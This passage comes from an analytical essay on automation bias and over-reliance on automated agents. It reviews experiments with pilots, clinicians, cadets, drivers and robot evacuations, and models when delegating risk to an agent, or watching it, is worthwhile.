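Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not overcome it. This makes sense if learned carelessness is the cause, because practice with a reliable machine teaches people that they don't need to check it. Parasuraman and Manzey also conclude that automation bias affects teams, and that training and instructions can't prevent it. Even if training can't eliminate the bias, it could still reduce it considerably.

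### Missing a failure while looking often enough

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised a basic objection to this research in *Attention and Complacency* (2000). A person with several things to watch can't look at all of them all the time, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. To prove complacency, a researcher has to show that the person looked less often than would have been best, not just that they missed failures.

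Suppose an operator steers by hand and sometimes glances at a gauge that automation controls. Each glance costs one point because the steering suffers. The automation fails once every 800 seconds on average, and each second of an unnoticed failure costs another point. If the operator glances at regular intervals, a failure lasts half an interval on average before they see it. The average cost per second is therefore

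(cost of a glance / interval) + (harm per second of failure × interval) / (2 × time between failures).

A longer interval reduces the first part and increases the second. The total is lowest when

interval = √(2 × cost of a glance × time between failures / harm per second of failure).

With these numbers, the best interval between glances is √1600, or 40 seconds. If an experimenter counts a failure as missed when the operator hasn't seen it within ten seconds, an operator who glances at the best interval will miss 75% of failures. Glancing every ten seconds would catch every failure in time, but the operator would lose about twice as many points overall.

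A second operator who glances every 80 seconds is complacent by this standard and misses 87.5% of failures. Over eight failures, the careful operator would miss about six and the complacent one about seven, so an experimenter who counted only misses could not tell them apart.

The best interval between checks also depends on how often the machine fails. If it failed every 50 seconds instead of every 800, the operator should check every ten seconds and would catch every failure. The same sensible operator would therefore seem vigilant with an unreliable machine but complacent with a reliable one.

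How often an operator should check also depends on who is exposed to the danger, because that changes the harm from an unnoticed failure. If sending an agent in the operator's place cut that harm to a quarter, the best interval between checks would double to 80 seconds, and the operator who seemed complacent would be checking as often as they should.

#### How much the objection explains

The objection explains some of the omissions in Skitka's experiment. Students without the aid had to notice an event themselves about every 40 seconds, while students with it had to do so only about every 11 minutes. By the square-root rule, the best interval between checks would be about four times as long with the aid, so even someone who checked sensibly would miss more of these events.

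Errors of commission are harder to excuse in this way. The aid's recommendation had already drawn the student's attention to a particular problem, and one glance at the gauges or map would have shown whether it was right. But the advice was usually correct, so a student might reasonably have decided that checking it every time wasn't worth interrupting the tracking task.

The 1993 results are harder to explain as sensible behavior. The constant automation, averaged over its two groups, failed about as often as the variable automation. If everyone had checked their machine at the best interval, the detection rates should have been similar, but they were 33% with constant automation and 82% with variable automation. People who can't predict a machine's reliability have an extra reason to check it, to find out how well it is working. Still, the gap is so large that probably either the people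 with constant automation checked far too little or the people with variable automation checked far too much, a mistake that Moray later called skepticism.

Researchers can meet the objection by setting a standard in advance. J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey did so in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008). Their participants ran a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. For each diagnosis, the researchers listed the readings needed to verify it and compared that list with the readings participants looked at. By this standard, a participant who skipped necessary readings was complacent even if the diagnosis was right.

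That method works well in a laboratory where researchers have designed every fault. Real operators seldom know how often a machine fails or how serious a failure will be, so they have to use their judgment to decide how often to check it.

### Whether complacency explains anything

In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel objected to the concept of complacency. If an investigator concludes that a pilot missed a failure because of complacency, and the only evidence of complacency is that the pilot missed the failure, the explanation is circular and adds no information about how it happened.

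Dekker and Hollnagel identified three faults in concepts such as complacency. People explain them by substituting other broad terms, such as overconfidence or boredom, rather than breaking them down into anything measurable. No observation can prove them wrong, because an investigator can always find complacency after an accident. People also extend them too easily from a laboratory task to any situation that looks similar. In addition, an investigator knows where the failure was and can easily forget that the pilot had many other places to look.

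In *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008), Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended these three concepts against criticism. They argued that each has a large body of evidence behind it, can be measured separately from performance, and leads to falsifiable predictions. Diagnosing an operator's problem also has practical value, because an overloaded operator needs different help from one who trusts the machine too much.

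The same defense against the charge of circularity works for complacency when researchers measure where people look. The attention-based account predicts that people will look less at an automated display when they have manual work to do and when the machine has been reliable, and eye tracking could show this to be wrong. But finding that people who missed a failure looked less than those who caught it does not show that they looked less than they should have. To show that, researchers need both a record of what the person looked at and a standard to compare it with. Accident investigators often have neither, so Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism applies fully to them.

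### Cadets and the public

Soldiers might be more prone to automation bias than other people because they have to decide quickly, or less prone because of their training. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

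In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those percentages include rounds where the AI was right. In rounds where its advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

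Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI made the cadets better judges of when to accept advice. This is encouraging, but another likely explanation is that the cadets were much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, hardly better than guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so many people in the public sample may have made a sensible decision that turned out badly. The statistical adjustment should remove some of this difference, but five practice rounds are only a rough measure of skill.

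The two groups also answered in different years, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Far more people had used AI by 2025, so the experiment can't separate the effects of military training from those of greater familiarity with AI.

One result does suggest good judgment by the cadets. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6% of the time when they read that it was still in testing. The public changed their answers about equally often in both cases.

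Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure probably far overstates aversion to algorithms, because the researchers seem to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. They analyzed 1,592 rounds, close to the 1,560 or so expected if they counted every easier round with AI advice (702 people, five easier rounds each, AI advice in four of the nine conditions). A person who was right from the start and kept their answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

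The experiment tested only errors of commission, because participants could correct an answer only if they received advice. It also involved no danger. A real mistake of this kind would mostly endanger the people in the aircraft or those it might attack, not necessarily the person identifying the aircraft.

### Clinicians with misleading advice

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes the largest of the recent clinical experiments, which involved 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Sometimes they worked alone, and sometimes they saw an AI's prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, notes on the patient's data, or both.

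Compared with working without AI, participants were 53% to 67% better at telling emergencies from other cases when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. A 100% drop would mean that they did not distinguish the two kinds of patient, and a larger drop would mean that they worried more about the non-emergency patients than the emergency ones. The most misleading cases included some that nurses handled easily without AI.

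These figures come from cases where the AI performed at its best or worst, so they don't show whether it would help or harm nurses on a typical shift. But they are good evidence that advice can override knowledge people already have. The researchers think the prediction changed how participants thought about the patient. They found no sign that participants had made less effort or deliberately left the decision to the AI, so laziness is an unlikely cause.

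Doctors trained to evaluate AI output critically also did worse when that output was wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included this training. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. For half the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases.

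Physicians whose AI recommendations contained errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 points, with a confidence interval of about 8 to 20. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the difference on those cases was about 28 points. About 70% of participants in each group consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

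The trial's conclusion that the errors caused automation bias goes further than its comparison allows. Even people who use advice well will do worse when errors are added to it. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. The evidence for automation bias would be stronger if physicians had skipped checks that would have exposed the errors, or ignored contrary evidence they had seen.

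*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study that gives a better idea of the effect of expertise. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experience of the radiologist | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
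|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that experts are susceptible too, and suggests that how susceptible they are depends heavily on their level of expertise. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the radiologists were responding to a simulated product, so the percentages may not carry over to a real clinic. The ten correct suggestions at the start also gave the radiologists a reason to rely on the product.

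Neither these clinicians nor any patients were in danger, because the cases were historical or invented. In a hospital, a mistake would harm the patient, and the nurse or doctor would risk blame and perhaps their career.

### A driver who knew about the fault

Being exposed to the danger themselves doesn't always keep drivers attentive. On March 23, 2018, a Tesla Model X hit a concrete barrier's damaged crash cushion at about 70 miles per hour on a highway in Mountain View, California, and the driver died. He was using Autopilot, which steered and controlled the speed but required him to supervise it at all times. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its investigation of the crash as *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation and a Crash Attenuator* (2020).

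Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane and into the area between the highway and an exit ramp. In the last six seconds before the crash, the car detected no hands on the steering wheel, and the driver neither braked nor tried to steer away. Phone records indicated that a game was active. The board attributed the crash to Autopilot's limitations and to the driver's lack of response, which it blamed on distraction, probably by the game, and over-reliance on the system. It also found that the car's method of checking drivers' attention was ineffective and had made complacency easier.

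This use of "complacency" stands up fairly well to Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism. The investigators had evidence of inattention besides the crash, and a clear standard to judge it by, because a driver using such a system must watch the road continuously. They blamed the car's design as well as the driver, so complacency was only part of their explanation.

The driver had told relatives that Autopilot had previously steered toward the same barrier, so he knew about the fault that killed him and probably did not think the system was infallible. Skitka's students similarly underestimated their aid and followed it anyway. People can know that a machine may fail and still not be looking when it does. A single fatal crash can't show how common this is, since investigators don't examine the trips on which an inattentive driver arrived safely.

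### When the machine is the one in danger

Almost all of this evidence comes from situations in which the machine itself was not at risk. The aircraft game did shift risk to the agent, but the agent never malfunctioned.

When an agent takes on the danger, its operator has less at stake and so has a good reason to check it less often, as in the example with the gauge. Learned carelessness also normally ends when a failure hurts or frightens someone, which may not happen if the agent takes all the damage. The operator could then keep checking less and less through several failures, especially if replacing the agent costs them nothing.

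An experiment could test whether moving danger from people to an autonomous agent makes them complacent. Two groups would do the same manual work with the same imperfect agent, but the agent's failures would damage the participant's aircraft in one group and the agent's own aircraft in the other. The researchers would need to track where participants look and calculate how often they should check the agent in each group. If participants in the second group checked less often than their lower stakes justified, moving the danger to the agent would have made them complacent.

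## When delegating risk becomes over-reliance

Delegating a hazardous subtask is a mistake if, given what the operator could have known at the time, doing it themselves or watching the agent more closely had a better expected outcome. The mistake is over-reliance if it comes from expecting too much of the agent or checking it too little.

The expected cost of a choice is its average loss over many repetitions, calculated by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding the results. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* uses expected cost to decide whether a person or a machine should look for faults, based on how often each would miss a fault or raise a false alarm and how much loss those errors would cause.

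### A worked example

Suppose that an operator who does a subtask themselves has a 10% chance of losing 100, for an expected loss of 10. If they send an agent instead, the expected damage to the agent is 4. There is also a 5% chance that the agent fails without anyone noticing, which would lose 200 and so adds 10 to the expected loss. Monitoring the agent takes time and attention worth 2, and prevents the loss in 80% of these failures.

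| Choice | Expected damage | Unnoticed failures | Monitoring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do it oneself | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Delegate without watching | 4 | 10 | 0 | 14 |
| Delegate and watch | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

The same order to the agent is the best choice for an operator who watches it and over-reliance for one who doesn't.

The best choice also depends on how often the agent fails. If it fails less than 1.25% of the time, watching it isn't worth the effort, and the operator should delegate and attend to something else. Between 1.25% and 10%, they should delegate and watch. Above 10%, they should do the subtask themselves.

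It is fair to judge operators only by the evidence they had or could easily have obtained. If a long and reliable record shows that an agent fails on 1% of missions, an operator who doesn't watch it has made the right choice, even if it then fails. But an operator who ignores a record showing a 5% failure rate is over-relying on the agent, even on missions where nothing goes wrong.

With a new agent, monitoring also builds up that record, so it is worth more than the table suggests.

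### Watching has to catch failures

Monitoring justifies delegation only if it catches enough failures. In the example, an operator who catches half of them has an expected cost of 11, which is higher than if they did the subtask themselves. Delegating has the lower expected cost only if they catch more than 60%.

People can easily think they are above that level when they aren't. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed a visible check, and sometimes contained a defect that passed the checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the defects that passed, while feeling highly confident. Some ran general checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others found evidence of it but misread it.

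A full record of the agent's actions may not prevent over-reliance. In Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues' *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants who reviewed such records missed small errors that had large effects. A redesigned display focused on the agent's steps gave useful context but could also give people a reason to accept a wrong result.

These studies show why an operator's own account of how carefully they watched is poor evidence of how many failures they would catch. However, nobody was in danger in the studies, and a software defect is probably harder to see than an aircraft flying the wrong way.

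### Whose costs count

An operator and their employer may disagree about whether delegation is worthwhile. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI, or delegate it and check the result. The worker chooses whatever is best for them, but the employer values success, failure and effort differently.

Suppose the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure, while the employer gains 14 or loses 12. These are the paper's default values. Suppose also that the effort of doing the task by hand lowers the worker's payoff by 4, and that the employer counts 30% of that effort. The results are as follows.

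| Choice | Value to the worker | Value to the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Do it by hand | 0.5 | 6.3 |
| Delegate without checking | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegate and catch about half of the errors | 3.7 | 8.1 |

A worker who is good at finding errors will check the AI's work, which benefits both the worker and the employer. If the worker is bad at finding errors, they will delegate without checking, which is good for them but bad for the employer. This worker isn't careless and has no false beliefs about the AI. Huang and colleagues call the result rational over-delegation.

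Physical danger can widen the gap between how an operator and a commander weigh risk. A pilot may care much more about surviving than about the price of a drone, while a commander also has to consider whether the mission succeeds. Anyone who accuses an operator of over-reliance should therefore specify whose losses they are counting.

The model also helps explain why people delegate everything. If the tasks are alike and delegating one is worthwhile, delegating all of them is too. A rational worker in the model therefore switches abruptly from doing everything by hand to delegating everything, and a small difference in how well they can check the work can determine which they do.

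### Is full delegation over-reliance?

Full delegation may still look suspicious because the operator keeps none of the danger. The argument against it has three premises:

1. The operator gives the agent all of the danger.
2. This costs the team something.
3. The operator could have known that it would.

The argument's conclusion is that the operator relies too much on the agent. Bowers and colleagues come close to making this argument when they describe an "over-fixation" on leaving the weapons to the agent in the aircraft game.

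The premise about danger is true of the full delegators, who left every weapon to the agent. It is less clear whether they lost anything by doing so. They gave up the chance of a very high score but did no worse than average, and probably only the faster players would have scored more by sharing the danger.

Participants could know that full delegation was losing them points only if they knew how well they would do near the weapons. They could have found out by trying it in an early round. Suppose an attempt gains 170 points if the participant is good enough and loses 195 if not, and that one attempt shows which is true. In the last round, an attempt is worth making only if participants think they have at least a 53% chance of being good enough. In the first round, a 22% chance would be enough, because a participant who succeeded could gain another 170 points in each of the three remaining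 rounds.

The full delegators are therefore most open to criticism if they never tried anything else. That would show a lack of curiosity about their own flying, but they may still have judged the agent well.

This exposes a gap in the argument, because all three premises could be true of an operator who understands the agent's limits and is simply too protective of their own aircraft. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) define over-reliance as a behavior, not a feeling, but also trace it to mistaken trust or expectations about the system. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that the operator expected more of the agent than the evidence supported or watched it too little. The aircraft experiment provides no evidence for that, and its agent never malfunctioned.

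A participant can over-rely on an agent without delegating everything to it. Someone who identifies half of the weapons themselves but never checks on the agent may rely on it too much, while someone who leaves every weapon to the agent and follows its health closely may not.

### An automated pilot that failed without warning

Agbeyibor and colleagues came closer to testing whether people watch an agent. In their 2024 experiment, 28 participants sat in a simulated aircraft cabin and classified ships along a coast while an automated pilot flew. Enemy ships damaged the aircraft if it came within weapons range.

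One version of the pilot followed a fixed search pattern, and the participant had to redirect it around enemy ships. The other avoided the ships itself. For each enemy ship, it calculated a safety value, h, which was positive outside the weapon's range and zero at the edge. It then chose the steering command closest to its planned one that satisfied

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h),

where α(h) shrinks to zero as h does. The aircraft could therefore approach a ship quickly from far away but had to slow its approach near the edge, and could not cross it. This works as long as some command satisfies the condition for every ship at once. When several ships closed in or their ranges overlapped, there was sometimes no such command, and the aircraft flew into range without any warning to the participant.

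With few ships, participants took hardly any damage with either pilot. With many, the avoiding pilot greatly reduced damage, though missions took longer. Its results were also more predictable. On a 0-to-1 scale that weighted damage and time equally, the middle half of scores spanned 0.057 with the avoiding pilot and 0.163 with the simpler one.

The avoiding pilot may have left people less aware of their surroundings. With many ships, 70.3% of participants passed a situation-awareness question after flying with the simpler pilot, compared with 44.4% after flying with the avoiding one. This difference did not appear with few ships.

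This drop is weaker evidence than it looks because the questions were different. One example for the simpler pilot was how many red targets had appeared, while one for the avoiding pilot was which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships, which may just be harder. The percentages also match about 19 and 12 correct answers out of 27, a gap of seven people. Neither example was about what the pilot was doing, so a participant could have failed both while watching it closely.

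Eye tracking showed no significant difference between the two pilots in how long participants looked at the control display. Some participants still did not redirect the aircraft when the avoidance failed, and it was damaged. Agbeyibor and colleagues describe this as over-reliance, but also suggest that participants may have been too busy classifying ships to watch the pilot as well.

By the expected-cost test, participants were probably right to use the avoiding pilot with many ships, since it reduced damage overall. Whether they should have watched it more depends on how much classification work they would have had to give up and whether they could have expected it to fail. A first silent failure is hard to foresee, but after taking damage from one, a participant would have had good reason to watch for another of the same kind.

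The participants were aboard the aircraft in this scenario, so using the avoiding pilot was not risk delegation.

### Following a faulty robot

People may also follow a machine that has just made a mistake in front of them. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment led by Paul Robinette, with 42 volunteers who did not know its real purpose. A hidden researcher controlled a robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" as it led them to a conference room. For some, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. For several others, it stopped, and an experimenter said it had broken down.

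*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* describes an experiment in which artificial smoke filled a hallway and set off an alarm while volunteers were in a conference room with the door closed. A robot then pointed them toward an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by. All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although it had just guided half of them badly.

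Following the robot to a back exit was not obviously foolish. There was smoke in the hallway, and a robot that is bad at finding a conference room may still know where the exits are. Better evidence of over-reliance comes from cases where the robot made obvious errors during the emergency. Participants questioned it then, but some still followed its directions toward a dark room blocked by furniture.

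The main result, that all participants followed the robot, is also less certain than it sounds, because only about 13 of them saw the robot perform badly before the alarm. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow such a robot, everyone in a group of 13 would follow it about 5% of the time.

In other experiments by the same group, however, people in simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2016) reports that a single mistake could greatly reduce trust. The researchers suspect that in the experiment with the alarm, time pressure made the robot an authority figure. Participants may also have guessed that the fire was staged and assumed that the robot was part of the exercise.

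Realistic emergencies are difficult to stage, so the researchers later turned to virtual reality. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) acknowledges that the earlier work left many factors unexplored. Virtual reality would make these factors easier to vary, but people may be as skeptical there as they were in the earlier simulations.

The 2016 paper called its result "preliminary evidence" (quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*), but it has still been influential. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) cites overtrust, along with legal and ethical concerns, as a reason for robots to keep out of people's way in an evacuation instead of guiding them.

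The evacuation experiment measured compliance rather than risk delegation, because the participants followed the robot's directions and would have faced the fire themselves. It is most relevant to operators who enter a place because an agent told them it was safe.

### Is there a minimum reliability?

A simple rule would be to stop using automation when its reliability falls below a fixed threshold. The best-known threshold is about 70%, from a 2007 analysis by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon. They took 35 comparisons of people working with and without an imperfect aid, and scored each from −2 to 2 according to whether the aid had significantly harmed or helped performance. A straight line fitted to the scores crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

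Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis more strictly for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know whether a program that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough. They replaced the scores with effect sizes, which measure how much an aid changes performance relative to the usual variation between people. Their line was

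effect size = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64,

which crosses zero at 65%. The confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, so the data can hardly distinguish a threshold that rules out many aids from one that rules out almost none.

Only two of Rein and colleagues' 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without them, a threshold could not have been estimated.

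A system's measured reliability also depends on which cases one counts. Suppose a warning system detects all ten real conflicts but also raises ten false alarms. It is right in 10 of 20 cases, or 50%. If one also counts 80 pairs of aircraft that never came close and triggered no alarm, it is right in 90 of 100 cases, or 90%. The aviation program was likewise above the threshold when the researchers counted every case in which it correctly gave no alarm, and below it when they counted none of them.

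Two aids with the same reliability can affect people differently. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, gave student pilots a traffic alert that was right 75% of the time. In one experiment, it made equal numbers of misses and false alarms. In another, it made four false alarms for every miss, and the pilots did better at detecting conflicts and at their other task.

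Even an aid that is right well over 70% of the time may not help. In Zhang, Zhou and colleagues' *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), students classified shapes with an aid that was right 82% of the time, one that was right 50% of the time, or no aid. They did not give correct answers significantly faster with the better aid than they did alone, and the worse aid slowed them down.

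A fixed threshold is even less useful for risk delegation, because it ignores how much is lost when the agent fails. The agent in the worked example works 95% of the time, and delegating to it without watching is still a mistake. Suppose a cheap robot fails on 40% of its missions, but each failure is obvious and causes a loss of only 10. Sending it has an expected loss of 4, compared with 10 for going in person. At 60% reliability, the robot is below Wickens and Dixon's threshold, but sending it is still the right choice.

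The threshold research shows that people don't always stop using an aid when they should. Wickens and Colcombe cite evidence that people may keep depending on an aid that is less than about 75% reliable, even when they would do better to ignore it.

### Too much and too little reliance in the same game

The same people can rely on an agent too much at one moment and too little at another. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed this in 24 quiz matches between teams that combined experienced human players with AI agents. The study included 23 players and 16 agents, and each team chose two agents per round.

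In one part of the game, any player could interrupt a question to answer it. A correct answer earned ten points, while interrupting with a wrong answer lost five and shut the whole team out of the question. A team that did not trust an agent could mute it for the rest of the game. A team that left it unmuted let it answer without knowing what it would say, so this is a fairly pure case of delegation.

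Muting raised the average scores of eight of the nine teams, and they captured 79% of the gain that perfect foresight would have allowed. But only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment. Teams muted too late 73% of the time, after the agent had already had a chance to lose them points, and too early 18% of the time. When they muted too early, they did so by about ten questions on average and gave up a lot of useful help. Perfect foresight is a harsh standard, however, because a team that waits for a few mistakes before muting an agent will always look late, even if waiting was sensible.

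In the other part, the humans agreed on an answer, saw both agents' answers, and then gave a final answer. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. They abandoned a correct answer for an agent's wrong one in 1.7% of cases, which Gor and colleagues call over-reliance. They failed to adopt an available correct answer in 3.9% of cases, which the paper calls under-reliance.

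The players were skilled and got to know the agents over several rounds, and the question writers had targeted known weaknesses of both humans and AI. The low error rates may not apply to people who are new to a task or can't see an agent's record.

#### What the measures miss

Both rates depend on who turned out to be right, so a sensible decision can count as an error. When one agent shared the humans' wrong answer and the other agent was correct, teams failed to switch to the correct answer 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but a team that weighed the evidence carefully might also have kept its answer, because two of the three answers agreed.

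*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. People can lose by following the AI too often or too rarely, or by failing to tell its good advice from its bad, and the framework measures these losses separately.

Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 40 cases. The AI is right in 30 and the person in 10, and a careful look at the evidence would show which. Someone who always follows the AI gets 30 right. Someone who follows it in 30 cases chosen at random follows it as often as they should, but gets only about 25 right. The first person relies on the AI too much but still does better than the second, who can't tell when to rely on it.

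Ibrahim and colleagues used language models to label 1,339 reported AI incidents by whether people had relied on a system without adequate checks. Such a count can reveal trends in what people report, but it can't show how risky it is not to check, because it leaves out the times when someone didn't check and nothing went wrong.

### Signs that separate over-reliance from caution

Since careful and over-reliant operators may give the same orders, the difference should appear in how they respond when something changes.

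| What changes or what to look for | Careful operator | Over-reliant operator |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is close to destruction | Pulls it back unless the task is worth the loss | Leaves its orders unchanged |
| The agent's record gets worse | Delegates less or checks more | Carries on as before |
| An unnoticed failure would cost more | Checks more often | Checks as often as before |
| The kind of check | Looks at something that would reveal the failure | Glances at the display or accepts a report of success |
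| The danger to the operator disappears | Takes back work they can do better | Still delegates everything |

Researchers could look for the first of these signs in the aircraft game. Each weapon earned 5 points, and losing the agent's aircraft took away 300. If a team could no longer earn the time bonus and the agent had one health point left, sending it after another weapon was worthwhile only if the chance of losing it was below about 1.7%. A full delegator who was following the agent's health should have stopped the search. One who let it continue had probably stopped watching, or had never worked out what the agent was worth. Bowers and colleagues have published the game's data, so researchers may be able to check this without a new experiment.

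The quiz teams showed signs of delegating carefully. They muted agents up to 30% more often on topics where AI was weak, such as music and spatial reasoning, and left them active on literature and military history. When their two agents disagreed, the teams' rate of picking the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. People who deferred to AI without thinking would not have improved like this.

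Other signs are easier to record but less informative. An operator may look at a display without taking it in, as some participants may have done with the automated pilot. Confidence is also unreliable, given how sure the programmers were about code with hidden defects. Constant activity doesn't prove that someone is paying attention either. One of the 12 people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment described long exchanges with an AI that consisted mostly of replies such as "yes" and "this did not work, fix this".

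The most direct test of over-reliance is to make the agent fail and see whether the operator steps in. One failure isn't enough, because even an operator who checks as often as they should will miss some. An operator who catches 80% of failures has a one in five chance of missing any one failure, but less than a 3% chance of missing at least three out of four.

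## Training and design that reduce over-reliance

Deliberately making an agent fail can test whether its operator is monitoring it and train the operator to do so. Other measures hold operators accountable for their results, periodically hand work back to them, or show them when to check the agent. Any of these measures can go too far and lead operators to check a reliable agent constantly or stop using it, which loses much of its benefit. If the agent was doing dangerous work, using it too little also puts a person back in danger.

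### Meeting failures in training

Warning people that a machine may fail reduces over-reliance less than letting them see it fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid might fail. During training, it worked perfectly for half of them but missed two of ten faults for the others.

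In the main session, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Among students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. The second group had also looked up more information while everything seemed fine, about 19 items a minute compared with 14. Each group had only about ten people, but the difference is large.

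This advantage disappeared after one failure. When the aid missed another fault later in the session, 22% of the warned students overlooked it, about the same as the 18% in the other group. The other group had apparently learned as much from a single failure on the job as the warned students had from two in training. Training with failures is therefore most valuable when the first real failure could be a disaster.

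The lesson also applied only to the kind of failure the students had met. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 74% of students accepted it, with no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, participants met wrong diagnoses in training and later checked diagnoses more carefully, but they were no more watchful when the aid was silent. An agent's operator would therefore need to practice with each main kind of failure, including silent ones like the automated pilot's.

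In a larger experiment with the same kind of simulation, reported in *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey gave half of 88 students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. At the end, everyone received a wrong diagnosis. Two of the students who had seen the early failure (4.5%) accepted the final diagnosis, compared with nine of the rest (20.4%). Because these numbers are so small, the size of the benefit is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that training can make errors from automation bias much rarer, even if it can't prevent them all.

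Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, five had looked at every reading that showed it was wrong, so telling people to check more often would not have helped everyone. Four of those five seem not to have taken in what they saw. They probably needed practice in working out what the readings meant.

Students who saw the early failure in this experiment checked 97% of the relevant readings, compared with 92% for the others, and did not take significantly longer. But their trust fell sharply and never caught up with the other group's, even after a long run of correct diagnoses. Operators who are free to switch an agent off might stop using it after such an experience and do the dangerous work themselves.

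Training can also mislead people about how often an agent fails. Suppose it fails in 20% of exercises but only 0.2% of real missions. An operator who believes the training figure overestimates the failure rate a hundredfold, and would check ten times too often under the square-root rule for the best interval between checks. Trainers can reduce this error by explaining that they added failures to the exercises and giving operators the real rate.

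### Making people answer for their decisions

Accountability addresses over-reliance that comes from a lack of effort, because people who expect to explain a decision have a reason to look for evidence first. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that students using an automated aid made fewer errors of omission and commission when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

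Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots of aircraft with computerized cockpits fly scenarios that gave them chances to make these errors. In this study, however, making the participants accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more, but that may be because conscientious pilots are more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Pilots already risk their licenses and their lives if they make mistakes, so the experimenters may have added little accountability.

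How much people rely on an agent also depends on what they are held accountable for. An operator who must justify any damage to an expensive robot may go in person instead of sending it, while one judged only on speed has little reason to check the agent.

### Returning work to the operator

Another approach is to have the machine hand a task back for a while, which researchers call adaptive allocation. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested it in 1996 with much the same tasks as in the 1993 complacency experiment. Some participants took over the engine gauges from the automation for the middle ten minutes of the second of three half-hour sessions. Afterwards, they detected significantly more of the automation's failures than participants who never took over. This worked both when everyone in a group took over on schedule and when only those who had been monitoring poorly did.

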